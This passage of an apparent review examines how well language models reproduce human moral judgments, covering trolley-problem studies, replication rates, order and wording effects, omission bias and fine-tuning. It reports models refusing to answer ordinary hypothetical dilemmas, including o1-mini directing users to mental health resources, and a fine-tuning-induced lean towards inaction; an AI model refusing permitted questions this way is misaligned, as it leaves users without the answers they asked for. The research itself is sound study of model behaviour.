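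Two larger projects went beyond moral judgment. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covers 133 published findings, mostly about the effects of media. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 randomly chosen experiments from psychology and management journals. The table separates main effects, where changing one factor changes people's answers, from interactions, where the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor.

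| Project | Models | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* | AI personas | 76% | 27% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 | 73% | 46% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 62% |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 76% | 63% |

These rates are much better than GPT-3.5's on Many Labs 2 and are evidence that models can predict the direction of many contrasts. The lower rates for interactions matter for moral psychology because some of its main claims are interactions, such as Greene and colleagues' claim that personal force matters more when the death is a means to an end. Interactions are also harder to detect in people, so the lower rates are not entirely due to a weakness of the models.

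GPT-4 reproduced fewer effects in experiments on sensitive subjects. It reproduced 77% of main effects in studies that did not include race as a variable and 42% in studies that did. Cui and colleagues also report lower rates for gender and ethics. The overall rate of 73% may therefore be too high an estimate for the experiments that matter here.

A high replication rate also doesn't show that a model can distinguish real effects from absent ones. Where the original studies found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Their effects were also generally two to three times as large as people's, on a standard scale for comparing correlations. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models might be picking up real effects that distraction and fatigue obscure in people. That could be true of some effects, but if the aim is to predict people's judgments, an effect that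 people don't show is an error. A researcher who relied on the models would therefore find departures that don't exist.

A more recent review of such work, in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), similarly finds that models' answers often correlate with people's and show effects in the same direction. But it remains uncertain whether the same statistical analysis would lead to the same conclusion when run on models' answers instead of people's.

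### Whose judgments does the model predict?

Averages also leave out disagreement. If 60% of people approve of an act, a good simulation should produce approval in about 60% of runs. Dillion and colleagues recognised that a model learns from millions of people but tends to reproduce only their most common view, so they suggested treating each model as a single participant. Almeida and colleagues raised the setting that controls how random GPT-4's answers are, because its default answers varied so little.

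Park and colleagues found that some of these uniform answers depended on the order of the options. When they asked GPT-3.5 about its politics, it chose "strongly conservative", the last option, in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3%. It also gave the chairman "a lot of praise" for the helpful side effect in 99% of runs, but "no praise" in 96% when the order of the options changed. An experimenter who tried only one order would have reported either no side-effect effect or an enormous one. But GPT-3.5 rejected the push in the footbridge case with the options in either order, and even when the prompt described a randomly chosen kind of person for it to imitate.

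Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reran Many Labs experiments on GPT-4o and several open models, and also had to leave out some effects because the answers did not vary.

A model that predicts an average may not be predicting the average of the group a researcher is studying. Dillion and colleagues expected the best results for Western English speakers and warned that a model could not predict the judgments of groups missing from its training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They asked several GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values: care,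 equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. They then compared the predictions with the answers of 90,802 people.

The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia cared about these values, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass, and the results reveal a key blind spot* (2026) reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The underestimates remained when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and put the questions to the models in those languages too, so the use of English probably doesn't explain them. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

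The human answers came from people online, who may be better educated and more globally connected than others in their countries. If that makes them more like Westerners, the models' true errors could be even larger. The study measured the values people endorse, not their verdicts on matched cases, so it can't show whether models misjudge departures abroad. There is reason to expect that they would, because some departures vary between cultures. For example, a model that gave everyone the typical Western answer would correctly predict the direction of the side-effect effect in Manhattan but not in rural Samoa.

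### Can models still help with pilot studies?

Most of the researchers who found these faults still see a use for language models in preparing experiments. Dillion and colleagues suggested trying out dozens of half-formed ideas on a model, checking whether draft questions work as intended, and comparing the model's answers with people's after collecting the real data. Cui and colleagues also recommend models for pilot testing, as do Schröder and colleagues, although the latter think psychologists should not use models as participants.

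Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, accept some of this but object that it falls far short of replacing human participants. They also doubt that models are suited to finding out where participants get confused, one of the main purposes of a pilot, because a model that is very good at processing text won't be confused where people are. Their most general argument is that when a model gives an unexpected verdict on a new moral scenario, only asking people can show whether it predicted something true about them or responded to an irrelevant detail of the wording. Even a much better model would have training data that stop at a fixed date, while moral opinion changes, as American attitudes to gay rights did in the 2000s.

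Harding and colleagues don't object to treating a model's answer as weak evidence, and Dillion and colleagues asked only for a small adjustment to one's prior beliefs. The size of that adjustment should depend on how often the model shows effects that people don't. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, half of them true, and keeps those for which the model shows a significant effect. At the midpoints of Cui and colleagues' ranges, she would keep about 38 of the 50 true hypotheses and 38 of the 50 false ones, so the screening would tell her almost nothing. This is a rough calculation, since some of the original null results may have missed real effects, and a stricter threshold for the model might work better. But it counts against using a model to decide which hypotheses to drop, especially since dropped hypotheses won't be tested on people and mistakes will go unnoticed.

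Models are more useful for tasks whose results people will check anyway. Fränken and colleagues, for example, used one to write matched items. A model can also flag draft pairs of scenarios that differ in more than the intended feature, which the experimenter can verify by reading them. Neither task requires the model's judgments of the scenarios to match people's.

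## Do language models reproduce the trolley asymmetry?

Language models usually get the direction of the trolley asymmetry right, approving of diverting the trolley more readily than of pushing the man. Even Delphi mostly did. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave it short versions of both cases and found its answers generally, though not entirely, consistent with the principle that harming someone as a means is wrong. The size of the gap is much harder to establish, because the same model can show a gap of 14 points or 100 depending on how the question is worded.

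### A reasoning model that looked more utilitarian

In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Their prompt for the switch case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes-or-no answer. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of runs and o1-mini in 99.2%. For the footbridge case, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. The researchers interpreted these differences as evidence of a shift in ethical stance, and asked whether smarter models might be more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic.

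*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and added GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering. He then ran four wordings 100 times each: the original, one that reversed the order of "Yes or No", one that described the scenario in full instead of naming it, and one that named it but asked "Is it morally permissible" instead of "Should I".

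Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that approved of diverting the trolley, then the percentage that approved of pushing the man.

| Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 7 | 88 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 2 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
| o3 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 6 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

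On the original wording, GPT-4o said yes to sacrificing one person for five in 14% of runs and no in 17%. In the other 69%, it refused or discussed the dilemma without choosing. Pfeffer and colleagues' headline comparison uses only the share of "yes" answers, so it counts those runs against utilitarianism along with the "no" answers, which makes GPT-4o look more reluctant to sacrifice the one. Once the prompt described the case, GPT-4o approved every time.

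Refusals also distorted the footbridge results, but there they made the reasoning models look less utilitarian. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini refused a third of the time, and in 28 runs it treated the question as a real crisis and pointed the user to mental health resources. Two-thirds of its clear answers approved of the push. Some benchmarks build this distortion into their scoring. *CORDA* (2026), which includes the footbridge case, counts a refusal as choosing the default outcome, on the grounds that inaction also has foreseeable consequences. That rule makes sense for a system that controls a switch, but it counts a chatbot's refusal to answer as a judgment that the five people should be left to die.

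The wording changed GPT-4o's verdict as well as how often it refused to give one. When Himmelreich also asked it "Should you pull the lever?", it gave a clear answer in 97% of runs (59% no, 38% yes). The phrase "Should I" isn't enough to cause the refusals, since the described version also uses it and produced none from GPT-4o in the switch case.

### Which models overshoot?

The described wording gives the fairest comparison with people, who normally read the whole story. With that wording, the trolley asymmetry is 100 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 51 for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. Among people, it was 30 points on the Moral Machine website and 54 in Many Labs 2. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a smaller experiment, found a gap of 38 points, with 64.6% approval in the switch case and 26.9% in the footbridge case before participants saw any arguments from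 a model.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have clearly larger gaps than all three human samples. o3's gap is close to that of Many Labs 2 and larger than the other two, and o3-mini's almost equals the Moral Machine's. But o3-mini approves of the push in 71% of runs, a higher rate than in any of the human samples, so a model can match the human gap and still be badly wrong about both cases.

The figure for o3 also depends on how one treats refusals. The model approved of the push in 43 runs, rejected it in 27 and refused to answer in 30, so it approved in 61% of its clear answers (43/70). It never rejected pulling the lever when the prompt described the case, so the gap among clear answers is 39 points instead of 51.

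The "permissible" wording changes the ranking, with gaps of 99 points for GPT-4o, 88 for o3, 47 for o3-mini and 8 for GPT-4o-mini. This wording is closer to the question in Many Labs 2, but it names the dilemma instead of describing it, and Himmelreich had no version that both described the case and asked about permissibility. Some of GPT-4o-mini's approval of the push may come from a tendency to answer yes. It answered yes to pulling the lever in every run, but when Himmelreich asked whether one should *not* pull it, it answered "Yes, don't pull" 91% of the time.

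A model's answers can also change with the date. On 5 March, GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30% of runs with the original wording. Nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model, it approved in 14%. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. This makes a model's trolley asymmetry harder to measure, because the version number apparently doesn't identify everything that affects the answer.

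### Newer models

Those four models are now old. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer ones on 100 scenarios, including the switch, loop and footbridge cases. The table shows the majority verdict of three runs without extended reasoning.

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
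| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Qwen3.5 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Gemini agrees with act utilitarianism in every case here, at least when asked what is permissible. Claude and GPT-5.5 give the verdicts of the unrevised doctrine of double effect. DeepSeek and Qwen accept the loop but reject the push, a combination that is a problem for that doctrine. Five models approve of the switch, three of the loop and one of the push. Approval among people falls in the same order, but no single model's approval rates are close to the human ones. The gap between the switch and the push is 100 points for four of the models and zero for Gemini.

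Three runs are too few to distinguish a model that approves 70% of the time from one that always approves. However, in each configuration, the verdict varied between runs on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

Madur's design is also a better test of whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian, because it switches reasoning on and off within the same model instead of comparing two models. Switching it on changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and in 6% to 9% for the others. DeepSeek described its own answers as utilitarian slightly more often (48%, up from 43%), while Claude, Gemini and Qwen hardly changed. These results show little sign that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. The test was weak for Claude, however, because it used an average of only 33 tokens (short pieces of text) on reasoning, compared with Qwen's 2,639.

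### What the answers depend on

The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways, so a gap between a model's answers to them doesn't alone show which difference caused it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used a broader set of dilemmas from Greene's research, which classifies them as "impersonal", like the switch case, or "personal", like the footbridge case. The study gave 60 scenarios, some with no moral stakes, to 30 people and two early versions of GPT-3.5. The people and both models endorsed the sacrifice more often in the impersonal dilemmas, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.69 for people, 2.23 for the older model and 12.11 for the newer one.

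Much of that 12.11 probably reflects how little the newer model's answers varied, but some of the difference is real. That model was also less willing than people to endorse the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, contrary to the popular idea that machines reason like utilitarians.

The personal and impersonal dilemmas use different stories, however, so they aren't matched pairs. *MoCa* (2023) identified a related problem with earlier trolley tests of language models. Those tests mostly varied the number of people on each track or attributes such as age and status, although psychologists had shown that many other factors affect people's judgments.

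In a cleaner comparison, Fränken and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the same ten generated scenarios that people had rated. Both models rated harm as less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when it was avoidable. Neither showed a clear difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. People's ratings showed the same pattern on all three features. But the models resembled people less than these averages suggest, because the link between judging that someone intended a harm and judging the act impermissible was weaker in both models than in people.

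This is the best evidence that models respond to the distinction between means and side effects, and not merely to the image of pushing someone. It doesn't show whether personal force also affects their judgments. The trapdoor version of the footbridge case would help test this, since people accept it more readily than the push. A model that rejects the two equally would apply the principle about means more strictly than people do.

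*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with Iranian participants who read the same dilemmas in Persian or in a second language. In the footbridge case, 37% of those reading in Persian and 35% of those reading in English would push the man, while both models refused. Another version offered a choice between pushing, throwing the switch and doing nothing. Among the participants, 27% chose to push, 34% chose the switch and 39% chose to do nothing. Both models chose the switch. As the paper describes that version, pushing saves five workers and the switch saves three, so the models did not choose the option a utilitarian would.

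Two of the hospital dilemmas show that models don't always exaggerate the human contrast. In each, participants rated a direct and an indirect way of sacrificing one patient to save five, from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). The human averages below come from the published distributions.

| Option | People, in Persian | People, in English | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a young man off his ventilator | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |
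| Reduce his oxygen by sharing the ventilator | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Use the organs of a patient who will never wake | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Give an elderly patient's intensive care to others | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4 | 5 |

In the ventilator case, the gap between ChatGPT's ratings of the two options was close to the gap in people's ratings, while Sonnet's was less than half as large. In the organ case, people barely distinguished the two options on average, and those reading in English slightly preferred taking the organs, but both models rated taking them three points worse. Perhaps the models treated the case like the familiar story of a surgeon who kills a healthy patient, while people gave more weight to this patient never waking up. Each model rating is a single answer, so it is only a rough indication. When the researchers tested newer versions, ChatGPT made the same choice as before 82% of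 the time and Sonnet 71%.

### Three questions that studies mix up

In nearly all of these studies, researchers asked a model for a moral verdict, and in some they then compared its answers with people's. But researchers can ask a model three different questions, and only one of them requires a prediction about people.

The first question is "What should I do?" or "Is this permissible?" If 17% of people approve of the push, a model that can predict this figure may still answer no every time, because it is giving a verdict rather than estimating public opinion. Its 0% approval across repeated runs is then not a mistake about public opinion, just as a philosopher's consistent refusal would not be. GPT-4o's 100-point gap should be read this way. Always siding with the majority in Many Labs 2 would produce the same gap.

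*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) asks a model for its judgment once for every person who judged a dilemma, then compares how the model's answers and the people's judgments are split. This shows whether the model's answers are as varied as people's. But the split in its answers isn't a forecast of people's judgments, because the runs vary through random sampling inside one model, and the model isn't asked to represent a population.

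In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told models to act as an ethics expert and gave them 27 scenarios from an online trolley game that had collected millions of votes. Every model diverted the trolley in the classic case, as did 73% of players. Every model also pulled the lever when that meant sacrificing "yourself", but only 38% of players did. A language model risks nothing by advising self-sacrifice, and its verdict is weak evidence of what it would predict people to choose.

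With the second kind of prompt, researchers ask the model to answer as a participant would. Over many runs, a perfect imitation would approve of the push about 17% of the time. Park and colleagues used a similar prompt when they gave GPT-3.5 random personas, but it rejected the push regardless of persona, an example of what they call the "correct answer" effect. The prompt in their main experiment was more ambiguous because it asked for an answer to a survey question without specifying whose opinion to give. A model that fails to imitate participants might lack information about how opinion varies, or might have it but be unable to reproduce that variation in its answers.

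The third question is what share of people would approve. Here the right answer is simply "17%", and one run is enough to give it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked chat models for such percentages on questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. One of their examples is a switch case in which diverting the train kills two people instead of five. For a question with two options, their score is in its simplest form

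*S* = 100 × (1 − |*p* − *q*| / |*p* − 0.5|),

where *p* is the true share and *q* the model's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a guess of 50% scores 0.

The formula shows the problem with treating verdicts as forecasts. GPT-4o's verdicts on the described cases were 100% for the switch and 0% for the push, while the Many Labs 2 results were 71% and 17%. As predictions of those results, the verdicts would score 48 for the push but −38 for the switch, which is worse than guessing 50%, even though the model picked the majority's side both times.

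Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, at 40.8 overall, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning did not help. Chat models predicted people's answers better when they stated percentages than when the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each option. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and an average over 20 datasets can't show how well any of them would predict the trolley asymmetry. Testing that would take two questions, one for each case, so it is odd that researchers have used thousands of runs to collect the models' own verdicts.

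### Dilemmas the models have already read

The switch and footbridge cases are poor tests for language models because books, papers and websites have discussed them for decades. Some of the answers in Madur's study show that the models recognized the cases. The prompt for the switch case mentioned no other dilemma, yet GPT-5.5 defended pulling the lever partly on the grounds that the one worker is not a means in the way he would be "in some other trolley variants". In the footbridge case, Claude compared the push with redirecting a threat in "the standard trolley problem". Madur concedes that the models' agreement on the easy cases may partly be recall of the philosophers' consensus.

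How much memorization matters depends on the purpose of the test. It is harmless if the aim is to find out what advice users will get, since a remembered verdict is still the advice. But a remembered verdict is no evidence that a model can work out a new departure from ethical theory for itself. Hu and colleagues argue that asking for percentages largely avoids this problem, because a model must predict a distribution instead of repeating an answer. That is plausible for most of their questions but less convincing for trolley cases, because the percentages are also famous and a model could repeat them.

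Any model that knows the trolley problem will recognise a runaway trolley and five people on the track, so describing the case in full, as Himmelreich did, doesn't disguise it. A better check is to keep the structure and change the story. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) includes a version of the switch case set in an airplane crash. Fränken and colleagues went further, using stories about architects and parks instead of trolleys, and the models still judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Memory of the trolley literature is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But GPT-4 both wrote the stories and helped judge them, and when writing them it could not reliably tell means from side effects until the researchers split the task into stages. The harms were also mild, so the result may not extend to killing.

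Some people have read about trolley problems too, but Bago and colleagues found effects of force and intention whether or not they excluded those participants. A similar test for a model could compare familiar and disguised versions of the same case, and add decoys that sound like the footbridge case but lack its moral problem. For example, a decoy could replace the heavy man with a heavy sandbag and keep the rest of the wording. If the model still refuses to push, its answer is based on the familiar story rather than on the moral problem.

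## Why do chat models exaggerate some human departures?

Chat models can exaggerate human departures besides the trolley asymmetry. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models prefer inaction more strongly than people do. The models also leaned towards answering "no", which people hardly did at all. The last of the paper's four studies traced both tendencies to chat fine-tuning.

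### Preferring inaction and saying "no"

In the first study, researchers gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas in which weighing costs and benefits conflicts with a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

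*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following can't explain this, because a rule-follower would act whenever the rule required it. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

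404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the two biases with a roommate who needs help around the time of an important call. The test for omission bias varies whether helping requires you to act. If you are already on the call, you have to leave it to help. If the call hasn't started and you are sitting next to your roommate, you can help by staying where you are. The test for a bias towards "no" keeps the situation the same and reverses the question. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" offer the same choice, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

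In the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 new participants. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum about personal quarrels. The results were similar. 404 Media gives these figures:

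| | People | Four chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose to help others when helping requires action | About half the time | About half the time |
| Choose to help others when helping requires inaction | About half the time | 99.25% on average |
| Difference between "yes" and "no" | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

The models seem to match people in the first row, but this may be two errors cancelling out. Suppose that a model's rate of helping is the human rate of 50%, plus an extra lean towards altruism *a*, plus or minus a lean towards inaction *o*. Then

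50 + *a* + *o* ≈ 99 and 50 + *a* − *o* ≈ 50,

which gives *a* and *o* both at about 25 points. When helping requires action, the two leans cancel. When it requires inaction, they add up. This assumes that the leans simply add, and a rate so close to 100% could hide even larger ones. Still, a researcher who tested only questions where helping requires action would have concluded that the models predict people well.

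The people in the table showed no preference for inaction, though other experiments find a moderate one. Models therefore exaggerate a departure that people show in some settings. The bias towards "no" is closer to a new departure than an exaggerated one, and it depends only on how the question is framed. It also varies between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o did not show it.

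### Testing for omission bias with paired frames

A single choice of inaction is weak evidence of a bias toward inaction, since inaction might lead to the better outcome. Cheung and colleagues therefore used pairs of cases in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) turned this design into a larger benchmark.

In one of their cases, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In the action frame, the friend will kill the deer only if you say so, and the question is whether you will. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them.

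| Answers (action frame, omission frame) | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No, yes | Goes on suffering in both | Consistent |
| No, no | Goes on suffering, then dies quickly | Omission bias |
| Yes, yes | Dies quickly, then goes on suffering | Action bias |

Someone who thinks a quick death is better for the deer should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks the deer should be left alive should answer the reverse. Answering "no" twice leads to opposite outcomes, so it can't express a view about which outcome is better. That pair of answers departs from act utilitarianism, but a theory on which doing harm is worse than allowing it might permit both. The frames also give the reader slightly different information. A competent friend who is ready to kill the deer has presumably judged that it should die, and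 a reader who was nearly undecided could reasonably give that judgment some weight.

Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas as pairs, 657 of which were usable. They prompted a model to answer each pair from five perspectives, those of utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight other models then answered these pairs without adopting any perspective.

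| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

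The rate of omission bias ranges from 0.063 for Gemini to 0.550 for the smaller Gemma. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Lee and colleagues don't claim this is a general law, because the models may also differ in training. Gemini's low rate is misleading on its own, because Gemini chose action in both frames more often than any other model.

These rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. The average across the eight models was about 0.30 on the selected pairs, but about 0.12 on a random sample of the excluded pairs. OMIT also has no human participants, so it can't show whether any of these models is more biased than people.

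A bigger problem with the format is that "no" always means inaction. Suppose a model ignored the scenarios and answered "no" at random 70% of the time. It would choose inaction in both frames in 0.7² = 49% of pairs, action in both in 0.3² = 9%, and the same outcome in the remaining 42%. The small Llama's actual figures are 49.1%, 5.0% and 45.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias reflects more than surface wording, but their design can't establish this. They would need to add questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

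The same caution applies to their attempts to reduce the bias. They tried four prompts:

- reason step by step before answering
- give a tentative answer, argue against it, then answer again
- imagine the same case with the default reversed
- state a moral principle in one sentence, then apply it.

The first and last prompts lowered the average rate of omission bias, and the other two raised it. Lee and colleagues think that models often start from a cautious "no", and that a model which commits to an answer too early uses its later reasoning to defend it. This explanation fits the prompt that asks for a tentative answer better than the one about reversed defaults, which doesn't ask for an answer until the end. The two successful prompts also made models more consistent across frames, but they increased action bias. Some of the drop in omission bias therefore came from models switching from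 inaction in both frames to action in both, which is no more consistent.

### What a "no" consists of

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar bias outside morality, using questions about legal texts. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, and Braun expected chat models to do the same. The study concluded that in English they lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

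His counts support a different reading, that the models moved away from the option named in the question, even when that meant answering "yes". When the question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", GPT-4o chose the first in 2,129 of 3,394 English cases. To be consistent, it should have answered "no" equally often when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their earlier choices implied. The original format may instead have drawn the models towards the first option.

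A model might lean towards "yes" or "no" because it favours a particular word, the option in a particular position, or affirming whatever the question proposes. To tell these causes apart, Huang (2026) varied them separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers from ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

Huang first asked the model, in separate questions, whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and reversed the order of "yes" and "no" for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest bias. When "yes" was printed first, it chose the course that served the greater good 91 percentage points less often if that required answering "yes" than if it required answering "no". Averaged over both orders, the gap is 70 points, which is due to the word itself. The other 21 points come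 from the word's position, so the gap would be 49 points with "no" printed first. Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the bias.

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B to detect a preference for affirming. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a gap of only 8 points in the first test, so it would have seemed almost unbiased from that test alone. With neutral labels, it strongly preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Other labels gave similar results. Cheung and colleagues' models leaned towards "no", but some newer chat models lean the other way, so the lean towards "no" is not a fixed trait of chat models.

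Reasoning helped in some cases more than others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap 70 points closer to zero and roughly halved Luna's preference for affirming. Claude Opus 5 had several biases without reasoning, but only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting. Low reasoning settings often couldn't help because the models didn't reason. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers at the low setting.

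The biases are strongest where a model is nearly undecided. Huang had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales to estimate their underlying stance θ, from −1 to 1, and then fitted the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *m* is how far the question format shifts the answer and *s* is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. Take *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.25. At θ = 0 the two formats give 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. At θ = 0.8 they give 98% and 92%, a gap of only about 7 points. A set of easy cases can therefore make a biased model look sound. Contested departures are often in the difficult range, where the format matters most.

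Huang also avoided the format by letting models answer in their own words and having other models classify their decisions. About 97.5% of the answers contained a clear decision, and two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored. The decisions correlated at 0.87 with the numerical ratings for the median configuration. Free text therefore seems a better way to find out what a model recommends. Huang didn't measure the preference for inaction separately, so the newest models may still exaggerate omission bias when they answer freely.

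### How fine-tuning creates or strengthens departures

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained to predict text, one was also fine-tuned for chat, and the third was Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no".

Because the versions share a starting point, comparing them is better evidence about the cause than comparing different companies' models. But the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of chat fine-tuning is responsible. The pretrained version's result is also ambiguous. A model that answered at random would show neither bias, so we would need to know that the pretrained version understood the dilemmas.

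Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that the biases came from training models on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. He thinks that people's ratings of individual answers are not enough to detect such problems. In the roommate example, "No, don't leave the call" and "No, don't stay on the call" can both sound sensible. A rater who sees only one of them cannot notice the contradiction, so training can reward both. Developers would have to present the questions in pairs and penalise inconsistent answers.

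*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) found that fine-tuning also strengthened the side-effect effect. The study tested pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main study. The models read 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths.

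Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier human study. Raimondi and colleagues measured the effect as

Δ = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for helpful ones.

The pretrained models' ratings of how intentional harmful and helpful side effects were largely overlapped. All three fine-tuned models rated harmful side effects as clearly more intentional than helpful ones, as people usually do, and the difference was largest in Gemma. The increase in this difference after fine-tuning was statistically significant for each model, but the 283 runs are repeated samples from one model and don't show how other models would behave. Small pretrained models may also give numbers that have little to do with the scenario, which would hide an effect. Checking whether they rate an accident as less intentional than a deliberate act would help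 rule this out.

To find where the effect arises, the researchers used layer patching. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next. Because the pretrained and fine-tuned versions have the same structure, one can run a scenario through both, replace the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's, and then run the remaining fine-tuned layers. If Δ then disappears, something that fine-tuning changed up to that layer was necessary for the effect.

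Raimondi and colleagues report that the effect is concentrated in the middle to late layers and that patching the pretrained model's activations into a single critical layer eliminates it. This is useful because it requires no further training, but it doesn't show that one layer produces the effect. Patching layer 20 of a 32-layer model, for example, discards everything the first 20 fine-tuned layers have done and keeps only the last 12. If the effect disappears, those 12 layers can't recreate it from the pretrained activations, though its cause could still be spread over many earlier layers.

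### Would a model trained on human answers predict better?

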